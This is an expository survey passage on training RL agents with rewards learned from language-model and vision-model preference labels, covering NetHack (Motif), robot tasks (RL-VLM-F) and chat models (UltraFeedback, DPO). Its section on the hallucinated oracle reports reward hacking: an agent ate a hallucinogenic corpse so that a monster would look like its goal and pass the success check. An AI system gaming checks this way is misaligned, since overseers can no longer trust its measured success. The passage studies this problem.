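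The agent receives the learned reward as soon as the door opens, so it explores more even before it has found anything behind a door. Conventional exploration bonuses reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it still has to discover which actions lead to them. *Motif*'s reward instead draws on what people have written about doors. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with reusable skills, notes that such rewards can be seen as process-based, meaning they assess intermediate steps as well as outcomes.

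*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect more clearly in a smaller experiment, a grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A reward learned from a language model's preferences rose at the key and again at the door. With this reward, the agent reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal.

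The same researchers compared learned rewards with value functions, which estimate how much reward an agent can still expect from a given situation. In three domains, the learned rewards resembled the value functions of well-trained agents more than those of beginners. A good value function already accounts for future consequences, so an agent given a similar reward has less to work out.

### Results in the game

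With the same learning algorithm, the agent trained only on the learned reward reached a higher game score than an agent trained to maximize the score itself. Combining the two rewards raised the score further.

The agents' behaviour helps explain this. The agent trained on the score hurried down the stairs, because new levels and their gold earn points, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on the learned reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The learned reward is therefore easier to learn from, but not necessarily a more accurate measure of the score.

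Motif did benefit indirectly from the game score, because the captions came from agents trained to maximise it and the prompt named events that raise it. A prompt without those hints still produced a good player, though a weaker one. Motif also needed little skilled play in its data. Performance barely fell when the team discarded pairs from games that scored above 700, but it collapsed when they lowered the limit to 400, which left only a few tens of thousands of pairs.

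Four other tasks give a single reward for reaching a goal. In three of them, the agent must reach the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained with the learned reward made substantial progress on the third-level and fourth-level tasks, where agents trained on the task reward alone, or with a standard novelty bonus, never succeeded. On the easier second-level task, agents trained with the novelty bonus did better in the end.

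The hardest task is to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. With both rewards, the agent completed it in about 30% of games. No one had previously reported meaningful progress on it without using human demonstrations.

Klissarov and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters as labellers, and success on the third-level task rose with model size. Rewarding every message equally, without a labeller, wasn't competitive.

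Changing the prompt also changed how the agent played. The team added an instruction to prefer one of gold, descent or combat and avoid the other two, then compared each resulting agent with one trained using a prompt without that instruction.

| Instruction | Change in the matching behaviour | 95% interval | A message that rose in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect gold | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% | "You hear someone counting money." |
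| Go down | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% | "You find a hidden door." |
| Fight | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% | "You hit the newt." |

The labeller sometimes applied an instruction too broadly. Under the combat prompt, the confirmation message for attacking the player's own dog also rose in the ranking. Killing the pet earns points, and the agent trained on the game's score did so in 99.4% of games. Under the usual prompt, the agent trained on the learned reward killed it in 33.4% of games, although this figure varied widely between training runs.

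### The hallucinated oracle

Klissarov and colleagues watched the agent that was completing the oracle task and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse.

A hallucinating character in NetHack sees monsters as other creatures in the game. The agent normally attacked approaching monsters, but while hallucinating it held back, even if the monster attacked. If the agent survived and was still hallucinating, the monster's appearance kept changing, for instance into a yeti, until it looked like the oracle. The task's success check tested for a nearby character that appeared to be the oracle, so it recorded a success.

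The paper's reward weights made a long wait for this worthwhile. Finding the oracle earned 50 points with a weight of 10, while the learned reward had a weight of 0.1. Before discounting, one success was therefore worth as much as 5,000 new messages that each scored one standard deviation above average. The learned reward may also have encouraged the agent to eat unusual things, because two of the highest-scoring messages are prompts about whether to eat a corpse.

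Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" to describe how two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately can produce bad behaviour together. They suspect that it could also happen with chat agents.

The description slightly understates the flaw in the task reward, which would always have rewarded a hallucinated oracle. An agent trained on the task reward alone didn't exploit this, but it made no progress towards the real oracle either. The learned reward taught the agent to fight and survive, and those skills made the exploit possible. Testing each reward separately would have missed the problem, so developers who combine rewards need to test the combination as well.

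Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include the case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising behaviours by AI systems. They argue that the common sense in large models doesn't prevent reward hacking and can enable more sophisticated forms of it. The NetHack agent fits this argument because it needed a competent player's skills to reach its false oracle.

The agent could also learn the intended task. When the team changed the check to count success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating, the agent still found the oracle, though less often. The fix was simple, but someone had to watch the games to see that it was needed, because the problem wasn't visible in the original 30% success rate.

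### Two wordings of one prompt

Rewording the labelling prompt while keeping the original success check also led to the intended behaviour. The new prompt referred to "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the model to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message showed improvement towards the goal. Agents trained on the resulting labels learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the real oracle.

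The two prompts produced no significant difference on the score task. Many styles of play earn points, so small changes in the reward may not matter much. The oracle task rewards one rare event, which the agent can reach in two very different ways. A slight preference for stairs over corpses could determine which way it discovers first, and reinforcement learning would then strengthen that behavior.

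Rewording the prompt changed what the NetHack agent was trying to do, whereas prompt changes in Google's experiments moved agreement with human labels by a few percentage points. The rewording changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered, and with only two prompts it can't show how often a small change has such a large effect. But nobody could have predicted from reading the prompts that one would produce an agent that hallucinates its goal. Measuring how often the two sets of labels agree might not reveal the problem either, because they could agree on nearly every pair and still differ on the few messages that steer the agent.

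The oracle task also complicates the finding about labeller size. The 70-billion-parameter model led to success on this task much more consistently than smaller models, but under the original prompt "success" included hallucinated oracles. The third-level task is better evidence because it doesn't depend on recognising a character.

### No comparison with human labels

*Motif* compares its reward with the game's score, the task rewards and novelty bonuses, but includes no agent trained on human preference labels. The results therefore show that AI labels can produce a more useful reward than some written by programmers, but not that these labels match those experienced NetHack players would have provided.

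A comparison with human labels would have been feasible, because the method worked almost as well with about 100,000 pairs. Christiano and colleagues' labellers needed three to five seconds to compare a pair of video clips. At that rate, labelling 100,000 pairs would take roughly 80 to 140 hours, though reading messages might take longer.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues found that agents trained on AI preferences averaged 89.93 across four domains, against 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards. This doesn't show that AI preferences are as good as human ones, because the human-designed rewards were formulas written for each task, not rewards learned from human comparisons. The AI average also includes robot tasks for which the researchers had first given the labeller extra training. They say the test wasn't meant to show that AI rewards are better, since an expert can always write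 more knowledge into a formula.

### Labelling while the agent plays

*Motif* needs a varied set of captions before training starts. Collecting them took an extra billion steps and relied on the game score, even for tasks meant to be learned without it. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement by labelling the captions the agent encounters during training. Its system, ONI, sends captions to a language model on a separate machine while the agent keeps playing. The model labels at most about 0.04% of what the agent sees.

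Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the labels need to be comparisons. One version of ONI has the model compare two messages and fits a Bradley-Terry reward to the results, as *Motif* does. Another has it judge whether a single message is helpful, and trains a classifier on the answers. The classifier matched *Motif* on every task except the oracle task, and the comparison version did not do significantly better than the classifier. The researchers suggest this is because the tasks cover only the start of the game, where few kinds of message appear. A finer ranking might matter more later, when an agent has to choose between a few coins and a rare artefact.

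A third version stored the helpful/unhelpful labels and looked them up, with no reward model. It did nearly as well as the classifier until the team kept only 1% of the labels. Its performance then fell sharply, while the classifier's held up because the classifier could label messages that the language model hadn't.

The results depended heavily on which pairs the model labeled. When Zheng and colleagues removed duplicate messages before forming pairs, the comparison version failed to learn. They suspect that common messages, especially the blank one, then appeared in too few comparisons. The agent sees the blank message constantly, so an error in its reward affects the agent far more often than an error in the reward for a rare message.

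Two further results make *Motif*'s success look less dependent on a strong labeller. *Motif* agents trained on labels from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B performed about equally well, in contrast to the earlier results with Llama 2. A newer small model may already know enough about the early game. A reward based on word similarity between each message and a written goal also came close to *Motif* on the standard tasks, without a language model. This reward also had to be divided by the count; without that division, it never led to success on the tasks with a single goal.

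The language model's labels worked for goals that word similarity can't express. Zheng and colleagues gave agents one of two opposite instructions, to collect gold without killing monsters or to kill monsters without collecting gold. The instructions contain nearly the same words, and the word-similarity reward produced nearly identical agents. With labels from the language model, each agent concentrated on the goal it was given.

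### Other tasks, and several rewards

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues tested four ways of getting a reward from a model on web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. They learned a reward from the model's preferences, asked it for a score from 0 to 5, had it write the reward as code, and measured similarity to a written goal. Only learning from preferences worked in all four domains. Direct scores were nearly as good on the web tasks but much worse on NetHack. Google's direct scoring used a weighted average, which is finer than a single written number, and this may partly explain why direct scoring did better in Google's work.

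They also replaced *Motif*'s count with an instruction. The labeller compared two sequences of events and was told not to favour repetitive ones. This worked about as well as the count when labelling continued during training and the reward model's input included recent history, but performance collapsed if either condition was missing. The history is needed because a single message doesn't show whether the agent is repeating itself.

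The labeller also has to know the rules of the game. When the researchers changed the meanings of Wordle's colours, the model's preferences matched good play very poorly. Llama 2 could label NetHack events because people have written about the game online for decades, which wouldn't be true of a new game.

It is also hard to describe a long plan with one learned reward. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate reward for each of five skills, such as exploring, descending and trading with shopkeepers. A language model then wrote code that switched between the skills to carry out a new task. Messages alone gave too little context for such specific rewards, so the labeller also received the character's dungeon level, its experience level and what had changed over the last 100 steps.

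| Place to reach | MaestroMotif, no training on the task | Motif, trained on the task | Agent trained on task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi, where the oracle lives | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

On three multi-stage tasks, MaestroMotif succeeded in 7% to 25% of games, while *Motif* succeeded in none. MaestroMotif used code to keep track of which stage came next, so the language model didn't have to express the whole plan as one number.

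*Motif* has since become a baseline for other methods. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own system, which builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings and keeps the parts that prove useful. Their system transferred better between tasks.

One reason for using a language model as a judge in 2023 was that it couldn't play NetHack itself. Klissarov and colleagues had tried using one as the player, and the agent made no progress. Newer models can play. In two games described in *Agent Plasticity* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 died with a score of 576 early in learning from experience, and later reached 25,822 using a control program and rules about when to use it. A learned reward is still faster, because the language model isn't needed after training. *Motif*'s training software ran at about 20,000 game frames per second on a single graphics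 card.

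## RL-VLM-F: comparing images of robot tasks

*Motif* could use captions because NetHack prints them, but a robot folding a cloth produces none, and the exact shape of a half-folded cloth is hard to put into words. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The VLM compares two camera images with a short statement of the goal, such as "to open the drawer", and chooses the image that is closer to the goal. A reward model learns from these choices, and a simulated robot trains on the reward.

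### The training loop

The policy and the reward model both start with random weights, so the robot's first movements are aimless. The program stores an image of every step. In the robot-arm tasks, it sends 40 random pairs of stored images to the VLM after every 4,000 steps.

The VLM labels each pair in two stages. Wang and colleagues first prompt it to describe each image and say whether the two differ in how well they achieve the goal. They then give it those written answers without the images and prompt it to output 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the text is inconclusive or describes no difference. When they prompted for the label in a single stage, success fell on three of four tasks.

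RL-VLM-F drops every pair labelled −1, whereas *Motif* counted "neither" as half a win for each side. Dropping these pairs makes sense if the VLM answers −1 because it can't see a difference that exists, since counting the pair as a tie would wrongly pull the two scores together.

Next, the program refits the reward model to all the labels so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward for an image lies between −1 and 1, so the gap between two images can't exceed 2, and the highest preference probability the model can predict is about 0.88. The bounded range keeps training on hard labels from pushing the scores apart indefinitely.

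Finally, the program rescores past experience. The policy learns from stored steps as well as new ones, and each stored step carries the reward that the model gave it at the time. Without rescoring, the policy would train on a mixture of old and new rewards. The loop then repeats with images from the improved policy.

Only the reward model and the VLM take images as input. The policy gets the positions of the arm and the objects directly from the simulator, which makes training easier.

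### Seven simulated tasks

| Task | Goal | Maximum number of VLM labels |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 10,000 |
| Open Drawer | Pull a drawer open | 20,000 |
| Soccer | Push a ball into a goal | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | Sweep a cube into a hole in the table | 20,000 |
| Fold Cloth | Fold a cloth diagonally | 500 |
| Straighten Rope | Straighten a rope | 12,000 |
| Pass Water | Move a glass of water to a target without spilling | 12,000 |

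Open Drawer, Soccer and Sweep Into come from Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Wang and colleagues made the images easier to judge by pointing the camera at the object and making the robot transparent. They also started the gripper close to the object. Google's Gemini Pro labelled the pairs for every task except Fold Cloth, where it did poorly. OpenAI's GPT-4V did better on that task, but a usage quota limited it to 500 labels.

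One baseline trained a reward model to predict scores from 0 to 1 that the same VLM gave to single images. Two others used CLIP and BLIP-2 to measure how well an image matched a text description of the goal, and used that score as the reward. A fourth, RoboCLIP, applied the same idea to video on the Meta-World tasks. RL-VLM-F outperformed all four on every task where they were tested, and the CLIP and BLIP-2 baselines solved only CartPole.

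A more demanding baseline used the same method but took its labels from the benchmark's own reward function instead of the VLM. Over five training runs per task, RL-VLM-F matched or beat this baseline on six of the seven tasks. The exception was Fold Cloth, which had the smallest label budget and probably the most difficult images.

On Sweep Into, the VLM's labels worked better than the true-reward labels. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because the benchmark's reward includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do to push it into the hole. The VLM's only description of the task was the goal sentence, which mentioned the distance between the cube and the hole. "True" rewards in robotics are formulas that somebody wrote, so labels that disagree with them can be better. No people labelled pairs in this experiment, so it doesn't show how human labels would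 have compared.

The same labelling also works on recorded data, which matters for real robots because random exploration is slow and can be dangerous. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained policies on fixed recordings. With recordings of random movements, the learned reward led to 91% success at opening a drawer, compared with 99% for the true reward and 19% when every step received the same reward. With expert recordings, even the constant reward led to 100% success, so success there reveals little about the quality of the labels. The researchers also used the method to train a real robot to help dress a person's upper body, and its policy outperformed their baselines.

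### Why comparing beat scoring

On Open Drawer, the reward model trained on scores gave every image a reward of zero, so the policy could not learn from it. Wang and colleagues think this happened because the VLM had scored most images 0, and always predicting 0 kept the error low.

Those zeros are defensible, since a drawer open by one centimetre doesn't count as open. But the VLM can also compare it with a drawer open by three centimetres, which is clearly better even though both attempts failed. An untrained robot fails nearly all the time, so it needs a reward that distinguishes between failures.

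The VLM here wrote a single number as its score, so the result doesn't rule out other kinds of scoring. Google's direct scoring averaged ten possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which can separate two images even when the most likely score for both is the lowest. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained reward models on a VLM's ratings of robot behaviour and found that balancing the ratings during training helped. Balancing addresses the same problem of one rating dominating the data.

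### When two images look alike

Wang and colleagues checked the VLM's labels against true progress, such as how far the drawer was open. They sorted the image pairs into ten groups by difference in progress. As the difference shrank, the VLM generally gave fewer correct labels, more wrong ones and more answers of −1. The pattern was clearest on CartPole, Open Drawer and Soccer. On every task, correct labels outnumbered wrong ones overall.

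As with Sun and colleagues' imprecise labeller, errors on close pairs harm the learned reward less than the same number of errors scattered at random. For example, a labeller that errs mostly on close pairs might be right 88% of the time when the true gap in reward is 4, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.4. The learned gaps are then all half their true size, so the reward still ranks the images correctly if there are enough labels.

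But pairs of similar images may matter most at the end of a task. To finish closing a door, the policy has to learn that a shut door is better than one that is almost shut, and the two look nearly the same. A labeller that is reliable only on very different images could help the robot close the door most of the way but help little with the last few centimetres, which determine whether the attempt succeeds.

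### A test with a 2026 labeller

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (August 2026), Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs tested RL-VLM-F on three Meta-World tasks with a much newer VLM, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. After a warm-up without labels, they collected four pairs every 500 steps. This is close to the original rate, but their runs ended after 100,000 steps, so each used only 728 pairs. They trained five policies per method and ran each final policy 20 times on its task.

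They mainly asked whether a VLM should rank several images at once. In these variants, the VLM ranked three, four or five images per query. The reward model learned either from the whole ranking, using the Plackett-Luce formula, or from all the pairs the ranking implies (ten for five images), using Bradley-Terry.

| Labels used for training | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
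| RL-VLM-F (pairs, two-stage prompt) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Pairs, one-stage prompt | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
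| "Oracle" | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Katkuri and colleagues don't define their oracle. Wang and colleagues used the word both for labels taken from the true reward and for policies trained directly on that reward. The second meaning seems more likely here. The 2026 paper calls ranking methods the best "preference-based" methods on two tasks where the oracle outperformed them, which suggests that the oracle didn't learn from preferences.

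What the gaps mean depends on how the oracle was trained. If it had learned from true labels on the same number of pairs, the 61-point gap on closing a door would mostly reflect errors in the VLM's labels. If it trained directly on the true reward, the gap also includes the performance lost by learning a reward from a few hundred comparisons, much of which might have been lost even with perfect labels. Katkuri and colleagues don't report the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna's labels, which would help separate the two explanations.

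On the drawer task, four of the oracle's five runs scored between 90% and 100% and one scored 45%, so RL-VLM-F's higher score there isn't evidence that AI labels beat the true reward. The gaps on the other two tasks are harder to attribute to chance, since a paired t-test on the published runs gives p-values of about 0.02 for the door and 0.03 for the button. Still, RL-VLM-F's success rate at closing the door ranged from 0% to 95% across runs, so the procedure sometimes produced an almost perfect policy.

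The results don't reliably distinguish the ranking variants. Katkuri and colleagues compared the two ways of learning from a ranking for each task and ranking size, for a total of nine tests. The smallest p-value was 0.045, for rankings of five images on the button task (26% against 7%). Correcting for the nine tests raised it to 0.405. With five runs that vary this much, the tests could detect only a very large difference.

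The number of labels and the choice of images seemed to matter more than their format, although these tests used only three runs each. On the door task, collecting five rankings of three images per round instead of one raised the success rate from 25% to 62%. On the drawer task, with one ranking of three images per round, choosing images from different stages of the task instead of at random raised it from 27% to 93%. Varied images may have helped because the VLM labels distinct images more accurately, or because they cover more of the task.

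*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to choose pairs. It queries the VLM only about informative pairs that the model can probably tell apart, because VLMs often give no answer when a comparison is visually difficult. It also gives the robot separate guidance from the VLM early in training. The average success rate was 88.9%, 23.3 percentage points above the baselines, and a real robot learned three manipulation tasks this way.

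The camera angle also affected the results in the August test. Katkuri and colleagues had to try several camera settings to find tasks that worked, and the VLMs they tried had particular trouble with grasping. The researchers chose tasks whose completion is easy to see and made the robot transparent, so their success rates are probably higher than they would be on a new task with an ordinary camera. In preliminary tests, a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policies even on a task that only required reaching.

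### Human correction of uncertain labels

One remedy is to have people label only the pairs that the AI labeller is likely to get wrong. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) used LIV, a labeller that takes little compute. Like CLIP, LIV measures how well an image matches a text. It compares two 50-step clips by adding up the similarity scores of the images in each.

The program then checks each label against the current reward model. It keeps the label if the model gives the labelled winner a reasonable probability. If that probability is below one in a thousand, the program treats the label as wrong and reverses it. It treats pairs between these limits as uncertain and sends some of them for human labelling. The human labels also train small extra layers on top of LIV, which improves LIV's later labels.

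On five Meta-World tasks, this method needed 1,000 human labels to match PEBBLE, a standard method, which used 2,000. Ghosh and colleagues don't say who provided the "human" labels, which may have come from the simulator's true reward instead of people.

Without any human labels, the method failed even with the filter. The reward model had been trained on LIV's mistakes, so it treated labels that repeated them as correct. Such a filter can remove isolated errors but can't detect consistent ones. The failure is weaker evidence about RL-VLM-F's labeller, because LIV can't describe or reason about images as Gemini can.

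The 2026 version of the method also accepts a large VLM in place of the human. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the method matched or exceeded RL-VLM-F with half as many Gemini labels. Each Gemini query took about five seconds, so 20,000 queries in sequence would take about 28 hours. The method's faster labeller took less than a hundredth of a second per query.

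### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Another remedy is to change the loss so that wrong labels have less influence. Let $P$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled winner. Cross-entropy is $-\log P$, and its gradient with respect to the reward gap has size $1-P$. The mean absolute error is $1-P$, and its gradient has size $P(1-P)$.

Suppose the reward model has learned from many other pairs that an open drawer is better than a closed one, and a new pair is labeled the other way. If the model gives the new label a probability of $P = 0.02$, the gradient on the reward gap has a magnitude of 0.98 under cross-entropy but only about 0.02 under absolute error. With absolute error, the new label therefore has almost no effect on the model. The same would be true of a correct label that contradicted something the model had learned wrongly.

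The absolute error also discards the strength of a preference, in effect taking a majority vote among the labels. If 70% of the labels on similar pairs favour A, the average loss is $0.7(1-P) + 0.3P = 0.7 - 0.4P$, where $P$ is now the predicted probability of A. This loss is lowest at $P = 1$, so the reward gap grows as far as the network allows. Cross-entropy is lowest at $P = 0.7$, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$.

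The evidence for using absolute error instead of cross-entropy is mixed. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, switching to absolute error improved results more than any other change. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, found no benefit on four Meta-World tasks with pairwise labels. They suggest this is because their VLM's main fault was position bias. If the VLM often chooses the second image regardless of content, and the order is random, its errors favour each image about equally, and cross-entropy already averages such errors out.

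The position bias in that experiment was severe. Ovis2, the 16-billion-parameter VLM, compared every pair of 100 images from a window-opening task in both orders and chose the second image in 9,361 of 10,000 comparisons, so it chose the same winner in both orders for at most 13% of the pairs. Its labels were 54.7% accurate on this task and no better than chance on two others. Labels from Qwen3-VL, an eight-billion-parameter model from another family, were 60% to 75% accurate in a simulated kitchen.

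*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on a VLM's preferences. To reduce the effect of wrong labels, it uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the policy is less likely to memorise individual errors.

### Using the labels only as a guide

Müller and Kudenko wanted a method that would work with labels this poor. They keep a simple task reward, which is 1 when the object is in its goal position and 0 otherwise, and use the VLM's labels only to help the robot find it. A reward model trained on the labels supplies a potential $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how promising a situation $s$ is. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

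$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted extras cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential of the final state is set to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends on where the robot starts, not on what it does, so the extra rewards can't change which policy is best. A robot earns some reward for half-closing a door but loses about the same amount if it opens the door again. Wrong labels therefore can't make a bad policy optimal, although they can slow learning.

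In the experiments, agents learned faster with this method than with the task reward alone on every task. Adding RL-VLM-F's reward directly to the task reward worked about as well on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others. On the button-pressing task, agents learned faster with this method than with a reward written by experts, although only 59.4% of the labels were correct.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the VLM with an artificial labeller whose accuracy they could set. On a door-opening task, clear gains began at 60% accuracy. When every label was wrong, the robot learned more slowly at first but eventually did better than with the task reward alone, perhaps because the misleading reward made it explore more.

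The guarantee depends on a task reward that reliably detects success. A simulator can easily provide one, but a real robot needs a sensor or a person to detect success. RL-VLM-F was designed for cases where no such reward is available and the only description of the task is a sentence stating the goal.

### Rewarding progress

RL-VLM-F gives each image a fixed score, which doesn't suit every task. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that must keep moving clockwise around a ring. The preferences are circular, so a score for each position can't express the goal.

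Their method trains a second network on the same VLM labels to compare two images directly. During training, this network compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier. The agent receives 1 for progress, −1 for moving backwards, and 0 if the network's output is uncertain or changes when the images are swapped. The final reward is the average of this number and the usual single-image score.

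Subtracting one single-image score from another worked less well than the comparison network, because errors in the two scores made the difference unreliable. Asking the VLM to judge progress at every step also worked less well and was much slower. The trained network smooths out some of the VLM's individual mistakes.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the labeller, the new method and RL-VLM-F both reached 100% success on six simpler tasks, including Open Drawer, Soccer and Sweep Into. These figures come from the best version of each policy during training, so they are a more lenient measure than the final results in the August test. On four Minecraft tasks, their results differed.

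| Minecraft task | RL-VLM-F | With relative progress | Reward written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 50% | 95% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 29% | 52% | 58% |

Each figure comes from three training runs with five attempts each, and RL-VLM-F's standard errors are between 22 and 38 percentage points. The individual gaps are therefore uncertain, though the method that rewards progress does better in all four comparisons.

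## UltraFeedback and the open chat models

Each robot in the RL-VLM-F experiments learned one task from at most 20,000 labels. A chat assistant has to handle almost any request, so its preference data must cover a much wider range of tasks. In 2023 the large AI companies had such data, but most developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, did not. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) set out to supply it, using OpenAI's GPT-4 as the labeller. Developers have used the dataset widely since then, and *PLC-DPO* (2026), a paper on training with noisy labels, still uses it for its main experiments.

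### From ratings to pairs

Cui and colleagues began with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and questions built on false premises. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models and included several sizes of the same model family. Models in one family tend to write in a similar style, so the same style appears in both good and bad answers, and a reward model can't easily learn to score style instead of quality.

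GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer expresses the right amount of uncertainty) and helpfulness. The prompt included all four answers, a description of what each score meant and an instruction to give a written reason. In a separate query, GPT-4 critiqued each answer and gave it an overall score.

The researchers turned the ratings into pairs by averaging each answer's four ratings and labeling the answer with the higher average as preferred. Four answers make six pairs, so 63,967 prompts could give 383,802 pairs. UltraFeedback contributed 340,025, and ties probably explain most of the difference.

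The average can hide a serious fault. Suppose one answer gets 5 for everything except truthfulness, where it gets 2, and another gets 4 for everything. The averages are 4.25 and 4.00, so the less truthful answer wins. A hard label then gives this 0.25-point win the same weight as a win by three points.

Ratings and direct comparisons can also produce different winners. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that they disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI labellers. Two winners picked at random would differ only half the time, so many of these disagreements were probably ties in one format but not the other.

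### What human labels added to the reward model

Cui and colleagues trained UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, using the margin version of the Bradley-Terry loss. The margin was the difference between the two answers' average ratings, scaled to at most 1. They trained one version only on UltraFeedback and another on UltraFeedback plus about 410,000 pairs with human preferences from three public datasets. They then measured how often each version predicted human choices.

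| Human-labelled test set | UltraFeedback only | With human data added | Did the added data include this source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues | 66.7% | 71.0% | Yes |
| OpenAI's summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% | Yes |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 68.4% | 73.7% | Yes |
| WebGPT question answering | 65.1% | 65.2% | No |

Human labels helped UltraRM on the three sources it had trained on and made no difference on the fourth. UltraRM seems to have learned about those particular labellers and kinds of text from the human labels, but not much about quality in general. Google's reward models trained on human labels had the same advantage on held-out pairs from the same source as their training data.

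Separate ratings may have improved accuracy. When the team replaced the average of the four ratings with GPT-4's single overall score, accuracy on WebGPT fell to 62.0%, though it barely changed elsewhere. However, GPT-4 saw all four answers together only when giving the separate ratings, so the gain could come from seeing the answers side by side rather than from rating each criterion separately.

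UltraRM also improved a chat model. Using it to pick the best of 16 answers raised the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 76.5% to 91.5% on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average win rate on three chat benchmarks from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 had both supplied the labels and judged these tests, so Cui and colleagues had three students judge a sample of 266 pairs. The students gave the trained model an average win rate of 64.3%, close to GPT-4's 67.3%. The gap was larger on one of the three benchmarks, where the students put the win rate at 46.3% and GPT-4 put it at 61.0%.

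On a larger sample of 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time. The students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time, and choosing at random between a win, a loss and a tie would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 did worse on coding, mathematics and logic, where it declared fewer ties than the students and more losses for the trained model. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results closely matched the students' verdicts. AI labels were about as good as another person's judgment on ordinary chat, but less reliable on questions with a correct answer.

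### Direct preference optimisation

Most developers who trained on UltraFeedback used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the chat model itself, instead of building a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation.

It starts from the formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty. If $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, solving that formula for the reward gives

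$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and we can read that reward off its probabilities. $Z(x)$ would be very hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels when we subtract one reward from another. If the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss for the policy $\pi_\theta$ is

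$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the reward gap between the two answers, as in the Bradley-Terry objective. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

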